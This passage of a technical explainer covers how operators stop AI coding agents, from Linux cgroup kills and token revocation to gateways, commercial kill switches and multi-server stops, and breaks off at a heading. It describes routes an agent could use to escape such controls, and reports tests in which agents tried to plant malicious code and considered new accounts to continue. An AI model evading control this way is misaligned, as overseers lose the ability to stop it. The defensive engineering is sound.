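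In 2009, someone asked on the kernel developers' mailing list how to kill a process stuck on a network file system. In *Re: stuck process in D state*, the kernel developer Zijlstra (2009) replied, "You can't, that's what D state means."

Linux had already made such cases rarer in version 2.6.25, which introduced a kind of sleep that still responds to fatal signals. The article *TASK_KILLABLE* describes this sleep, which lets SIGKILL end many processes that are waiting for a dead file server. But not every kernel operation uses it, as eklitzke points out in *Uninterruptible Sleep*, so a process can still get stuck in a way that SIGKILL cannot end.

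A stuck process is less dangerous than it looks because it isn't running any of its own code. Once SIGKILL is pending, the kernel will end the process before returning control to the program, so it won't run any again. However, the operation it was waiting for may still finish. For example, a write to a file server that went offline could take effect hours later, when the server comes back. Until then, the process keeps its memory and file locks. To get rid of it, the operator has to repair whatever it is waiting for or restart the machine.

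### Reused process numbers

Linux identifies processes by number, and it reuses the numbers. Suppose the supervisor records that the test runner is process 511. The test runner finishes, and the kernel later gives the number 511 to a database. If the supervisor then tries to stop the test runner by killing process 511, it kills the database instead.

A process file descriptor avoids this mistake because it refers to one particular process, even if the system later gives that process's number to another. According to the Linux man-pages' *pidfd_send_signal(2)*, a signal sent through the descriptor fails with an error if the process no longer exists. The supervisor should get the descriptor when it starts the process. If it asks for a descriptor for process 511 an hour later, when that number belongs to the database, the descriptor will refer to the database.

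A supervisor can also use the descriptor to confirm that a process has ended. The kernel marks the descriptor as readable when the process ends, according to the Linux man-pages' *pidfd_open(2)*, so the supervisor can wait for that change.

A more common check is to send signal 0, which only tests whether the number is in use. This can wrongly suggest that the process is still running, because the test also succeeds if the number now belongs to the database or to a zombie. A zombie is a process that has ended but whose parent hasn't yet collected its exit status. It runs no code and can't do any harm.

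### Killing a coding agent's whole process tree

Suppose the coding agent has also started a development server to test a web page over several rounds. The server has to outlive the command that started it, so the command uses `setsid`. According to the Linux man-pages' *setsid(2)*, this gives the server a new session and a new process group with no other members. A process group is a set of processes that a single signal can reach, and a session is a set of process groups, usually those started from one terminal. The command then exits, and init becomes the server's parent.

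The supervisor can try to kill the agent in three ways:

| Process | Number | Process group | Kill the harness | Kill process group 500 | Kill the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 500 | 500 | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| Shell | 510 | 500 | Keeps running | Ends | Ends |
| Test runner | 511 | 500 | Keeps running | Ends | Ends |
| Development server | 520 | 520 | Keeps running | Keeps running | Ends |

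`kill -KILL 500` ends only the harness. A minus sign before the number sends the signal to the whole process group, as GNU's *kill* documents, so `kill -KILL -- -500` also ends the shell and the test runner. The server keeps running because it is in group 520. The command still reports success, because signaling a group succeeds if the kernel delivers at least one signal.

.NET's function for killing a process tree would miss a server like this as well, because the command that started it has already ended.

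A control group, or cgroup, does include the server. Control groups are a Linux feature for managing a set of processes together, for example to limit their memory use. According to the kernel's manual for the feature, *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), every process belongs to exactly one control group, and a new process starts in the group of the process that created it. `setsid` changes the server's session and process group but not its control group. So if the supervisor put the harness in a control group called `agent-17` before the harness started anything, all four processes are in it. Moving the harness later would not move the children it already had.

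To kill the group, the supervisor writes 1 to the group's `cgroup.kill` file. The kernel then sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in any groups below it.

The supervisor could instead read the list of processes in the group and kill them one at a time, but it would miss any process started after it read the list. Suppose the list contains 500, 510, 511 and 520. Before the supervisor gets to 511, the test runner starts process 530. The supervisor kills all four processes on its list, and process 530 survives. A program that constantly starts copies of itself could survive such a loop for a long time.

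The kernel patch *cgroup: introduce cgroup.kill* uses a flag to catch processes created while a group is being killed. The kernel sets the flag on the group before it starts killing and clears it when it has finished. Whenever a new process appears in the group, the kernel checks the flag and, if it is set, immediately sends the process SIGKILL. The kernel also prevents anyone from moving processes between groups during the kill.

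### How the kernel reports that the group is empty

Each control group apart from the top one has a file called `cgroup.events`. Its `populated` value is 1 if the group or any group below it contains a live process, and 0 if none does. After a successful kill, the supervisor would see this:

```
$ echo 1 > /sys/fs/cgroup/agent-17/cgroup.kill
$ cat /sys/fs/cgroup/agent-17/cgroup.events
populated 0
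frozen 0
```

The value may still be 1 for a moment after the kill, since processes take time to exit. The kernel sends a notification when the value changes, so the supervisor doesn't have to keep reading the file.

Unlike a handler's return, the cgroup's `populated` field covers processes that the harness's developer never knew about. The field is 0 when only zombies remain in the group. If a process is stuck in uninterruptible sleep, `populated` stays at 1, so the supervisor can detect that a process remains.

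The report covers only the processes in the group, and there are two ways for an agent's process to be outside it.

An agent with administrator rights can move a process to another control group before the kill. An ordinary user needs write access to the process lists of both the destination group and the closest group above both source and destination. An agent that runs under its own account without that access can't move a process out of its group. Even if the administrator lets the agent manage smaller groups inside `agent-17`, it can move processes only within that part of the hierarchy.

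The agent can also ask a program outside the group to start something for it. In the running example, the system's scheduler starts the new harness at two in the morning, so the harness starts in the scheduler's control group and not in `agent-17`. The same happens if the agent has permission to control Docker, a widely used program for running containers, because Docker's background service starts the process. The supervisor could correctly read `populated 0` while a container the agent had requested was still running.

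### Process namespaces

Containers usually add another boundary, the process namespace. Processes in a namespace are numbered separately, starting at 1, and can't see processes outside it. Process 1 in the namespace acts as init and adopts orphaned processes.

If process 1 ends, the kernel kills every other process in the namespace with SIGKILL, according to the Linux man-pages' *pid_namespaces(7)*. That would include the development server, even though it runs in its own session. After that, nobody can create a new process in the namespace. A process's namespace is fixed when it starts, and its children can join only the same namespace or one nested inside it, so they can't escape by joining the host's namespace.

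An operator on the host can therefore stop everything in the namespace by sending SIGKILL to its process 1, which can't block or ignore the signal when it comes from outside the namespace. Processes inside the namespace can't kill process 1 this way, so the agent can't accidentally bring down the container with SIGKILL.

A program without a SIGTERM handler normally ends when it receives the signal. Process 1 is an exception, because the kernel delivers SIGTERM to it only if it has registered a handler. A harness without a handler would therefore end at once on a developer's laptop but keep running if it were process 1 in a container.

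Killing process 1 ends the whole container only if the container has its own process namespace, as the kernel proposal *cgroup: add cgroup.signal* points out. Some containers share a namespace with the host or with other containers. Killing the main process of such a container does not end its other processes, so the operator needs the control group to end them.

### Job objects on Windows

Windows has a similar feature called a job object. The supervisor creates a job and puts the harness in it before the harness starts work. Child processes join the job automatically. The supervisor can then call `TerminateJobObject` to end every process in the job, and check the job's count of active processes until it reaches zero.

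Job objects have gaps too. A setting called "breakaway" lets child processes leave the job, so the supervisor should keep it off. Processes that the agent starts through Windows Management Instrumentation, a Windows administration service, don't join the job, for the same reason that the scheduler's processes don't join `agent-17` on Linux.

The Windows setting `KILL_ON_JOB_CLOSE` is particularly useful for a kill switch. It ends all the processes in the job when the last program holding a reference to the job releases it. If only the supervisor holds a reference and the supervisor crashes, the agent stops too. Unlike Microsoft's callback switch, this fails closed, but a bug in the supervisor can make the agent lose unsaved work. A Linux control group has no such setting, so its processes keep running without the supervisor.

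### How long containers wait before using force

Most systems that run containers or services send SIGTERM, wait for a grace period, and then send SIGKILL to any process still running. The default grace periods differ a lot. The last column assumes an agent that ignores SIGTERM and keeps deleting five emails a second.

| System | Who gets SIGTERM | Default wait | Emails deleted during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
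| Docker | The container's main process | 10 seconds | 50 |
| Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines | The main process of each container | 30 seconds | 150 |
| systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems | Every process in the service's control group | Usually 90 seconds | 450 |

All three let the operator choose a different period. `docker kill` skips the wait and sends SIGKILL immediately.

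The grace period only helps if the SIGTERM reaches the harness. Many containers start with a shell script that launches the harness. The script is then process 1 and receives the SIGTERM, which a shell doesn't normally pass on. The harness keeps working for the full ten seconds and is then killed without having saved anything. Developers can avoid this by having the script replace itself with the harness, which still needs its own SIGTERM handler, or by using Docker's `--init` option, which adds a process 1 that forwards signals.

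### What destroying a virtual machine adds

A container shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own. If the hypervisor destroys the virtual machine, it also ends that kernel and every process running on it.

Turning off the whole machine helps when killing a control group inside it might fail. An agent with administrator rights inside the machine could have moved its processes between groups or replaced the program that lists them, but neither would keep those processes running once the machine is off. A process stuck in uninterruptible sleep also ends, because the kernel operation it was waiting on ends with the machine. Scheduled jobs on the machine can't start a new harness while it is off.

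A virtual machine often runs as a process on a Linux host, so the operator can end it with SIGKILL. It can also get stuck like any other process, for instance if its disk is on a storage server that has stopped responding.

With `virsh`, a common tool for managing virtual machines on Linux, `shutdown` asks the machine to shut down, while `destroy` stops it immediately, like pulling out the power cable. Despite its name, `destroy` doesn't delete the machine's disk, so any scheduled jobs saved there will still be scheduled if someone starts the machine again.

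### The whole sequence, with times

A supervisor can combine these mechanisms into one procedure. The times here suit a coding agent whose handler normally needs a few seconds.

| Time | Step | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Ask | Suspends automatic restarts, then sends SIGTERM to the harness |
| 0–10 s | Wait | Watches the harness's process file descriptor |
| 10 s, or as soon as the harness exits | Force | Writes 1 to `cgroup.kill` |
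| Up to 5 s later | Confirm | Waits for `populated` to become 0 |
| If it is still 1 | Escalate | Looks for a process in state D, then destroys the virtual machine or restarts the server |
| After confirmation | Block restart | Removes the scheduled job and keeps restarts disabled until a person allows them |

Even if the harness exits cleanly after three seconds, the supervisor should still forcibly stop any remaining processes, because the harness may have left the development server running.

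Suspending restarts has to come first, although the permanent block comes last. Service managers often restart a program that dies unexpectedly, sometimes in well under a second. If the supervisor kills the harness without first suspending restarts, a new one may be running before the supervisor has finished checking on the old one. Stopping the service through systemd avoids this, because systemd doesn't restart a service that someone stopped on purpose. If Kubernetes is configured to keep one copy of the agent running, it replaces deleted containers, so the operator has to set the number of copies to zero.

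Ten seconds is too long to wait if the agent is destroying data. The operator can kill the agent immediately or freeze it first. Writing 1 to the control group's `cgroup.freeze` file pauses every process in the group, and the `frozen` value in `cgroup.events` changes to 1 when they have all stopped. The agent's processes can't undo a freeze by sending each other signals, as they can with SIGSTOP. The operator can then look at what the agent was doing before deciding whether to kill it, and SIGKILL still works on frozen processes.

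A frozen harness can't run its handler, so it can't save anything. If the operator unfreezes it to let it save, the problem may resume too. Freezing also doesn't cancel requests that have already left the machine.

If the machine is unreachable, none of these steps can be confirmed from outside, and the operator needs a different method.

### What a forced stop costs

SIGKILL destroys everything the agent held only in memory. For a coding agent, this can include the list of steps it had finished and its conversation with the model, which may be hundreds of rounds long.

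When the operator kills the control group, data that the harness had already handed to the kernel usually survives, even if it isn't on disk yet, because the kernel is still running and can finish writing it. Destroying a virtual machine also destroys its kernel and any data the kernel hadn't yet written, so a file that looked saved a second earlier may be missing or damaged when the machine next starts. That is a good reason to try killing the control group first when nothing suggests that the agent has tampered with the system.

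Regular checkpoints reduce the amount of work lost when a process is killed. If the harness saves its state every five minutes and each save takes one second, checkpointing adds about 0.3% to the running time. A kill at a random moment loses two and a half minutes of work on average and about five at most. Saving after every tool call reduces the loss further, and for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model, the extra time is probably too short to notice.

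The harness has to write its checkpoints carefully, because SIGKILL could arrive during a save. The usual method is to write the new checkpoint to a temporary file and then rename that file over the old one. If SIGKILL arrives before the rename, the old checkpoint is still intact.

The harness needs an additional record for actions on other systems. Before pushing code to the code host, it can note what it is about to push, and afterward it can add the result. If the harness restarts and finds only the first note, the push may or may not have happened, so it can check the code host before trying again. Without these notes, it might push the same code twice or treat a push that never happened as complete.

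A checkpoint also preserves whatever made the stop necessary. If the agent went wrong because it had read malicious instructions on a web page, those instructions are probably still in the saved conversation, and resuming would give them to the model again. Before resuming, someone should read the checkpoint or go back to one saved before the problem began.

With good checkpoints, the harness has little left to save when it receives the order to stop. The grace period can then be much shorter, and an operator who isn't sure whether an agent is dangerous has less reason to hesitate before forcing it to stop.

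### A tool that uses these kernel features

Governator (2026) is an open-source program that runs coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and checks their work before accepting it. According to its documentation for version 1.0.2, published in August 2026, Governator runs the agent in its own control group. When the run is over, it freezes the group, kills it, and checks that no descendant of the agent is left. The developers call this check an "extinction proof".

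Governator waits until then to record the final state of the agent's files and decide whether to accept them. Otherwise, a leftover process could change the files after Governator had compared them with the original code, and the accepted version would differ from the one it had checked.

Governator's developers also claim that the program blocks all 25 attacks in their own test suite, some of which involve surviving processes. This is weaker evidence than an outside evaluation would be. On Macs, which have no control groups, Governator is supposed to refuse any operation that needs one.

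Governator's developers describe it as a tool for "cooperative coding agents" and state that it doesn't stop a compromised process with equivalent shell access. Governator relies on SIGKILL, which needs no cooperation from the process, but an agent with the same access as Governator could kill Governator first, or have another service start a process outside the control group. Running the agent under a separate user account would prevent it from killing Governator. To prevent it from starting processes outside the control group, the operator also has to remove its access to services that can start programs on its behalf.

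## Can an agent be cut off without stopping its process?

A coding agent needs a network connection, credentials that other systems accept, and a model to generate its next action. An operator can take any of these away while the harness keeps running. That helps when a process is stuck in the kernel or runs on a machine the operator can't log in to. It also leaves the harness's memory intact for an investigator.

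The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations always to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent. Because stopping the AI process may not be enough, the NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the infrastructure that runs the model. The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance.

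The table shows what each kind of cutoff does to the coding agent. None of these cutoffs cancels actions the agent has already sent to other systems.

| What the operator removes | What stops at once | What continues | Who must hold the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | New connections to the model, the code host and other machines | The test runner and anything else that needs only the server | Whoever runs a firewall that the agent can't administer |
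| Credentials | Requests for new tokens, and use of the old token wherever the service checks with the issuer | Model calls, local work, and access to services that don't check | The organisation that issues the tokens |
| Model access | New instructions from the model | Commands and scripts that are already running | The model provider, or whoever runs a proxy in front of the model |
| Tool calls | Every call that has to pass through a gateway | Model calls, tools already running, and any route around the gateway | Whoever runs the gateway, outside the agent's process |

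### Blocking the network

A firewall controls which network connections may pass. A rule on the agent's own server is easy to add, but an agent with administrator rights there can delete it. It is safer to block connections in the hypervisor, in the cloud provider's network settings or on a separate device.

It also helps to restrict the network before anything goes wrong. The NCSC recommends denying connections by default where possible and listing the exceptions. If the coding agent may reach only the model provider and the code host, the operator has two entries to remove in an emergency. Without such a list, the operator can still block everything, but by then the agent may have contacted hundreds of other systems. Where a list is too crude, Turner reports, the NCSC suggests a proxy that holds unusual requests until a person approves them. (A proxy is a program that passes requests on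 for another program.)

Many firewalls apply their rules only when a connection opens, so an upload already in progress can continue after the operator adds the block. The operator has to close existing connections too. The block should also cover other machines in the same building or cloud account, because the agent could send its traffic through one that still has internet access.

Blocking all network traffic can also shut out the operator. If the supervisor receives its orders over the same network, nobody can then tell it to kill the control group. A separate management connection that the agent can't use avoids this.

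The NCSC ranks network restrictions in four levels, from unrestricted access at the lowest to no external network access and a locally hosted model at the highest. The highest level is the safest in normal operation, but it leaves no external connection to cut. The harness can keep calling the local model as long as both are running, so the operator needs a separate way to break that link.

### Revoking a token

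Suppose an issuer gives the agent an access token at 12:00 that is valid for 60 minutes. The agent misbehaves, and an administrator revokes the token at 12:05. The token may still work at 12:06, depending on how the code host checks it.

Many tokens contain the agent's name, its permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The code host can check the signature with the issuer's public key and compare the expiry time with its own clock, without contacting anyone. Both checks still succeed at 12:06, because revocation changes the issuer's records but not the agent's copy of the token. The code host accepts the token until 13:00, 55 minutes after the administrator revoked it.

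If the code host instead checks the token with the issuer on every call, it refuses the next call after 12:05. Some services briefly store the issuer's response to avoid repeated checks, so they can keep accepting the token until the stored response expires.

A shorter token lifetime limits the damage without requiring services to contact the issuer. If a token lasts $L$ minutes and an administrator revokes it $t$ minutes after issue, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it for another $L - t$ minutes, which is at most five minutes for a five-minute token.

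The last column of the table applies these times to the agent from the previous section that deletes five emails a second.

| Token lifetime | How the service checks | Longest use after revocation at minute 5 | Emails deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Signature and expiry time | 55 minutes | 16,500 |
| 60 minutes | Asks the issuer, remembers the answer for one minute | 1 minute | 300 |
| 60 minutes | Asks the issuer on every call | None | 0 |
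| 5 minutes, renewed as needed | Signature and expiry time | 5 minutes | 1,500 |

Checking the token with the issuer on every call is the fastest way to cut off an agent, but it adds a delay and makes the service depend on the issuer. If the issuer is offline, the service can refuse everyone, which stops the well-behaved agents too, or accept everyone, which lets a revoked token work again. Tokens that expire after five minutes need renewal twelve times an hour, which for 1,000 agents is a modest load of between three and four requests a second. A few minutes of continued access is probably acceptable for most tools, but for payments or deletions, checking with the issuer is worth the delay.

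Revoking an agent's current token doesn't help if the agent can request another. Okta, a company that manages logins, describes a kill switch for AI agents that blocks new tokens in three manual steps: an administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent's existing tokens remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. If other agents use the same authorization server, disabling it would presumably cut them off too.

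An agent often has other credentials besides access tokens. The NCSC also counts API keys, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and sessions that are already logged in as credentials. An SSH key may have no expiry date, so someone has to remove it from every machine that accepts it. A logged-in session can outlast the token that opened it if the service checks the token only at login.

Keeping the credentials away from the agent can avoid much of this. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests a proxy that adds them to outgoing requests. The harness sends its request to push code to the proxy, which attaches the token and forwards the request. When the operator blocks the agent at the proxy, its next request fails, even if the code host would accept the token for another 55 minutes.

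An agent may also look for new credentials. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents, mostly running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. After people raised alarms, the agents considered creating new accounts to continue. The institute had switched off safeguards that public versions would have and had not restricted the agents' internet access, so ordinary users are less likely to see this behaviour. Still, the tests show why an operator facing such an agent should block the network as well as revoke its tokens.

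### Refusing the model calls

If the model provider rejects the harness's next prompt, the harness receives an error instead of a new command. It then has no next step to carry out, unless the developer has set it up to switch to another provider or to a model on the same machine.

Refusing an agent's model calls doesn't stop work that needs no further decisions from the model. If the model has written a script that deletes old files one at a time, and the harness has started it, the script will delete all of them even if the model becomes unavailable. Refusing model calls is therefore a good way to stop an agent that is exploring or spending money, but a poor way to stop a destructive command that is already running.

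The provider is well placed to hold this control because it runs the model on its own machines. A company that uses agents can also put a proxy between its agents and the provider, and block one agent there without affecting the others. The proxy has to be the only route, because a harness that has its own key and can reach the provider directly can bypass the block.

A company that hosts its own model is responsible for separating the agent from the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC advises running agents apart from the services that run the model, where possible. If both are on one server and the agent has administrator rights, the agent could restart a model that the operator had shut down.

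The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, has proposed building the control into the hardware. Advanced AI chips would run only with a valid operating licence, so withholding the licence would cut off a model's computing power, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The think tank says versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also suggests that countries with such chips would have to coordinate, because chips without the mechanism would keep working.

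A cutoff of this kind is easy to reverse, which is risky because many programs retry failed requests. When the operator restores access, the harness may send the same prompt again and carry on with whatever caused the alarm. Before restoring access, the operator should kill the harness or at least read the saved conversation.

### Sending every tool call through a gateway

A tool gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's requests to act and carries out only those on a list of permitted actions. To cut off the agent, the operator removes all of its permissions.

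Governance SDK's `enforce()` function can also reject actions, but only if the harness calls it. If the harness tries to bypass a well-placed gateway, the action fails, because the gateway holds the credentials and has the only connection to the outside.

A coding agent usually has a shell, and a shell command can contact the code host directly, bypassing the gateway. The operator therefore has to block all of the server's outgoing connections except the one to the gateway. Commands that use no network, such as one that deletes the project's folder, also need a gate or a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach).

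Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, try to define when such a control really constrains an agent and when it only asks for cooperation. They require four properties:

1. **Process separation.** The control runs in a different process, and the agent can't change its code, settings or stored data.
2. **Enforcement on the only path.** Every action with consequences passes through the control before it takes effect, and the agent has no other way to perform it.
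3. **Failing closed.** If the control is unreachable or returns an invalid answer, the action fails. If the control is missing at startup, the agent doesn't start.
4. **Signed evidence.** Each permitted action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can check, signed with a key that the control doesn't hold.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit lacks process separation, because its policy engine runs in the same process as the agents. Dobrin and Chmiel illustrate the only-path requirement with an example from the launch of Galileo Agent Control, a rival product. In that example, the check on an agent's output may have worked perfectly, but the agent got around it by performing the same action through a different tool.

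Signed evidence helps someone discover that the control has been approving requests it should have refused, for example because an attacker has taken it over. It doesn't stop anything, so the other three properties matter more for an emergency stop.

#### What Dobrin and Chmiel built

The Unfireable Safety Kernel is an open-source Rust program that authorises or refuses the actions of an AI system running in another process. Despite its name, it isn't part of an operating system. Requests pass through four checkpoints before they reach it, and any checkpoint can refuse a request. The checkpoints are in the web server, in the application, at each tool and in the client library, which is the code that contacts the safety kernel.

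If the safety kernel is unreachable when the agent starts, the agent is supposed to refuse to run. If the connection fails later, the agent may continue only for a short tolerance period before its actions stop. An agent that crashed the safety kernel would therefore disable itself. An attacker could shut down a company's agents by making the kernel unreachable, but that is usually better than letting them run unchecked.

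A setting called the autonomy ceiling serves as the kill switch. When the operator sets it to zero, the safety kernel should refuse every change the system requests, including harmless ones.

#### What the tests covered

Dobrin and Chmiel tested the safety kernel on a copy of a production system in which an AI program improves its own components. They replaced the program with an adversary that mixed ordinary improvements with attempts to rewrite safety-critical parts, such as the policy and the safety kernel itself. The kernel blocked all 704 attempts and allowed the 296 ordinary changes. With the ceiling at zero, it blocked another 300 changes, 91 of them harmless.

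The paper also reports a separate campaign of 6,240 hostile authorisation requests, which used methods such as forged instructions and reused tokens. None succeeded. The large number makes the result look stronger than it is, because a rule that refuses one forgery will normally refuse a thousand of the same type. The variety of attacks is more informative, and the paper lists eight classes for the part of the campaign that tested the decision function alone.

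They also used a program called Kani to prove that part of the safety kernel fails closed. This part is a "circuit breaker" in the client library, which stops sending requests after repeated failures and allows a single trial request after a waiting period. Its decision depends on which of three states it is in and on two yes-or-no conditions, which gives 12 possible cases. Kani verified that the breaker lets a request through only when it should. The proof doesn't cover the code that signs tokens and evaluates policies, which has only been tested.

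The circuit breaker is also on the side that makes the request. Dobrin and Chmiel themselves argue that an agent that controls its process can bypass any code in that process. If the client library runs there, such an agent could ignore the breaker, and protection would depend on the checkpoints outside the process.

The main limits are these:

- The authors tested their own product and had not yet commissioned an outside team to attack it.
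- They assumed that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that stores policies. They didn't test either assumption.
- They confirmed the decisions to allow or refuse a change, but not whether the permitted changes then took effect.
- The system under test was a deterministic world model that modifies itself, not a language model with a shell and a browser. A coding agent has many more ways to act, so ensuring that there is only one path is harder.

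Safety measures also add delay. With 20 requests at once, about one in a hundred took half a second or longer. The production system met a much stricter limit of ten milliseconds, but performance got worse in a brief test with 100 simultaneous requests. The authors haven't yet measured how the safety kernel behaves under sustained heavy load.

Dobrin and Chmiel believe that theirs is the only released system with all four properties, but papers describe similar designs. For example, *From Craft to Kernel* (2026) presents Arbiter-K, in which the model can only propose actions and a trusted program checks them against resource limits and access lists before they affect anything outside.

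### What the commercial kill switches do

Several companies sell products called kill switches for AI agents, but these act in different places. The descriptions in the table are the makers' claims, some taken from trade press reports.

| Product | What the maker says it does | Where the block takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch | Ends the agent, prevents it from starting again and cuts its access to the company network | The agent's machine and the network |
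| MuleSoft Agent Kill Switch | Blocks the agent's identity, revokes its tokens and blocks the credentials it uses | A proxy in front of the model, and the credential system |
| JetStream AI Kill Switch | Revokes one agent's permissions and leaves other agents running | The system that grants permissions |
| Okta for AI Agents | Prevents the agent from getting new tokens | The token issuer |

CrowdStrike's product is the only one of the four whose maker clearly claims to end the process. It is part of Falcon Guardian, which CrowdStrike (2026) introduced on 1 September as a tool that enforces rules on the device where the agent runs (the endpoint). The kill switch came later and was available immediately, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. When Cyber Daily covered Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike was still planning a gateway for traffic to models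 and tools. It had connected an earlier detection product to other firms' gateways, including JetStream's, in June 2026.

Acting on the endpoint can stop a destructive local script, which a model proxy can't do. But it works only on machines with CrowdStrike's software, and if the agent has copied its token elsewhere, ending the process doesn't invalidate the copy.

MuleSoft's announcement claims more for its kill switch than its manual does. In the announcement, MuleSoft says that an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole customer account, and that the agent can't ignore or evade the order because the control plane enforces it. In the manual, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the switch blocks an agent's access to a model proxy. An administrator has to install it on each proxy separately, and it works only on gateways that customers run themselves.

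The proxy recognises the agent by an exact match on a value in its token, such as `claims.act.sub`. If someone types `Agent-17` into the list of blocked agents and the token contains `agent-17`, the agent keeps its access. Administrators normally leave that list empty and quarantine agents from a review page instead. This avoids typing errors but still depends on every agent having its own identity.

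MuleSoft also claims that restoring an agent returns it to the exact state it was in before the freeze, with no data to repair. That may be true of the agent's access settings, but it can't be true of everything the agent was working on, since a blocked agent may leave a job half done in another system.

JetStream links each agent to a set of permissions and to a person responsible for it, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. Revoking the permissions is supposed to stop only that agent, and an operator can restore them. As in the token example, how quickly this works would depend on whether the services the agent uses check its permissions on every call or only when they expire.

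### Finding the right agent in time

Commenting on CrowdStrike's product, Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objected to Cybernews that knowing when to stop an agent is harder than stopping it. Someone has to notice the harmful behaviour and work out which agent is responsible before the damage is done.

The same objection applies to the other products. MuleSoft claims that every agent carries a verified identity, even when agents pass work to each other, and that each alert names the agent and what triggered it. But according to the manual, an administrator has to set up detection rules first, and without them the software forwards every request and detects nothing. It also never quarantines an agent automatically, because a person has to review the alert first. Okta's switch has no automatic trigger either, and the company tells customers who need a fast response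 to configure their own monitoring alerts and write down the manual steps.

Detection can fail entirely. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. An operator waiting for an alert would never have used the kill switch against those 20, however fast the switch was.

Human review takes time too. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI changed its procedure so that an AI monitor alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sensible because a team that can't decide still stops the agent. But an agent that deletes five emails a second can delete 9,000 in half an hour. Replacing tokens that expire after five minutes with instant revocation would save at most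 1,500 of those emails, so shortening the review would help more.

One way to shorten the delay is to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, an article on earlier NCSC advice, says teams should do this. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh, vice president of product management at the software company Checkmarx, adds that this person must be able to stop the agent "without a meeting."

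Cutting off an agent is also usually easier to undo than killing it. An operator who blocks the wrong agent's model access can restore it a minute later, and the harness still has its memory. So it makes sense to cut off an agent on fairly weak suspicion and investigate afterwards, as long as an interruption won't do serious harm. If the operator can't tell which of twenty agents is responsible for a problem, blocking all twenty for ten minutes may be better than finding out first.

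Identity records don't always identify the responsible agent, though. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, agents working towards the same goal shared accounts. The name in a log may then belong to an agent that didn't take the logged action, and revoking that agent's token leaves the responsible agent with access to the other accounts.

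## How can an operator stop agents on many machines and check that they stopped?

Suppose a company runs the coding agent on 40 servers, each with a supervisor that can kill the agent's control group. A separate program, the coordinator, sends all 40 supervisors an order to stop the agent. Within two seconds, 39 of them reply that their control groups are empty, but server 17 doesn't reply.

A server that doesn't reply may have crashed, which would have stopped the agent. It may be overloaded and about to reply. Or it may have lost its connection to the coordinator but still be able to reach the code host, so the agent is working normally. As Axios points out, strong AI systems run across many computers, so an operator can't stop them by unplugging one machine.

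### Why silence proves nothing

The coordinator can't tell these cases apart by waiting for a reply. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that if messages and machines can be arbitrarily slow, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that a group of machines will reach a common decision when even one of them may crash. The other machines can't know whether one that hasn't replied has crashed or is about to send a message that would affect the decision.

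*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies programs that list the machines they suspect of having crashed. It judges them by completeness, meaning every crashed machine ends up on the list, and accuracy, meaning working machines stay off it.

A time limit makes completeness easy because a dead server never replies, but accuracy is harder. If the limit is five seconds, a server that pauses for eight seconds goes on the list even though its agent is about to resume. A 60-second limit avoids that mistake, but the coordinator then takes a minute to detect a real crash. A working server with a broken connection still goes on the list.

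Chandra and Toueg also proved that machines can reach decisions with a detector that makes mistakes, as long as most of the machines work and the detector eventually stops suspecting at least one working machine. So a suspicion can be enough to choose a replacement for server 17, but it isn't evidence that the agent on server 17 has stopped.

### Deleting the record of a running agent

Kubernetes, the container manager, has a command that makes this mistake easy. Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods, on machines called nodes. A program on each node, the kubelet, starts and stops that node's pods, and a central server keeps the list of pods.

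Some applications need pods with fixed names, and Kubernetes tries to run at most one pod under each name. If a node becomes unreachable, Kubernetes keeps listing its pod as "Terminating" or "Unknown". According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, the entry disappears only if the kubelet comes back and kills the pod, if a person or Kubernetes deletes the node's record, or if a user forces the pod's deletion.

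A forced deletion removes a pod's entry without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the pod has ended. Kubernetes can then start a replacement under the same name while the original is still running. If the pod runs a coding agent, two copies may push conflicting changes to the same project while the operator's list shows only one.

The command to force-delete a Kubernetes pod prints a warning that it won't check whether the pod has actually stopped. The warning appears in an old Red Hat example using Kubernetes 1.6, in which one pod was stuck because its node wasn't running, and a second copy was already a minute old.

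The Kubernetes documentation says that a user who forces a deletion is asserting that the pod will never contact the others again. An operator can reasonably assert that after switching off the server, but not just because the node is unreachable. For an unreachable node, the documentation recommends repairing the connection first, or deleting the node's record once someone has confirmed that the node is dead.

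### Leases

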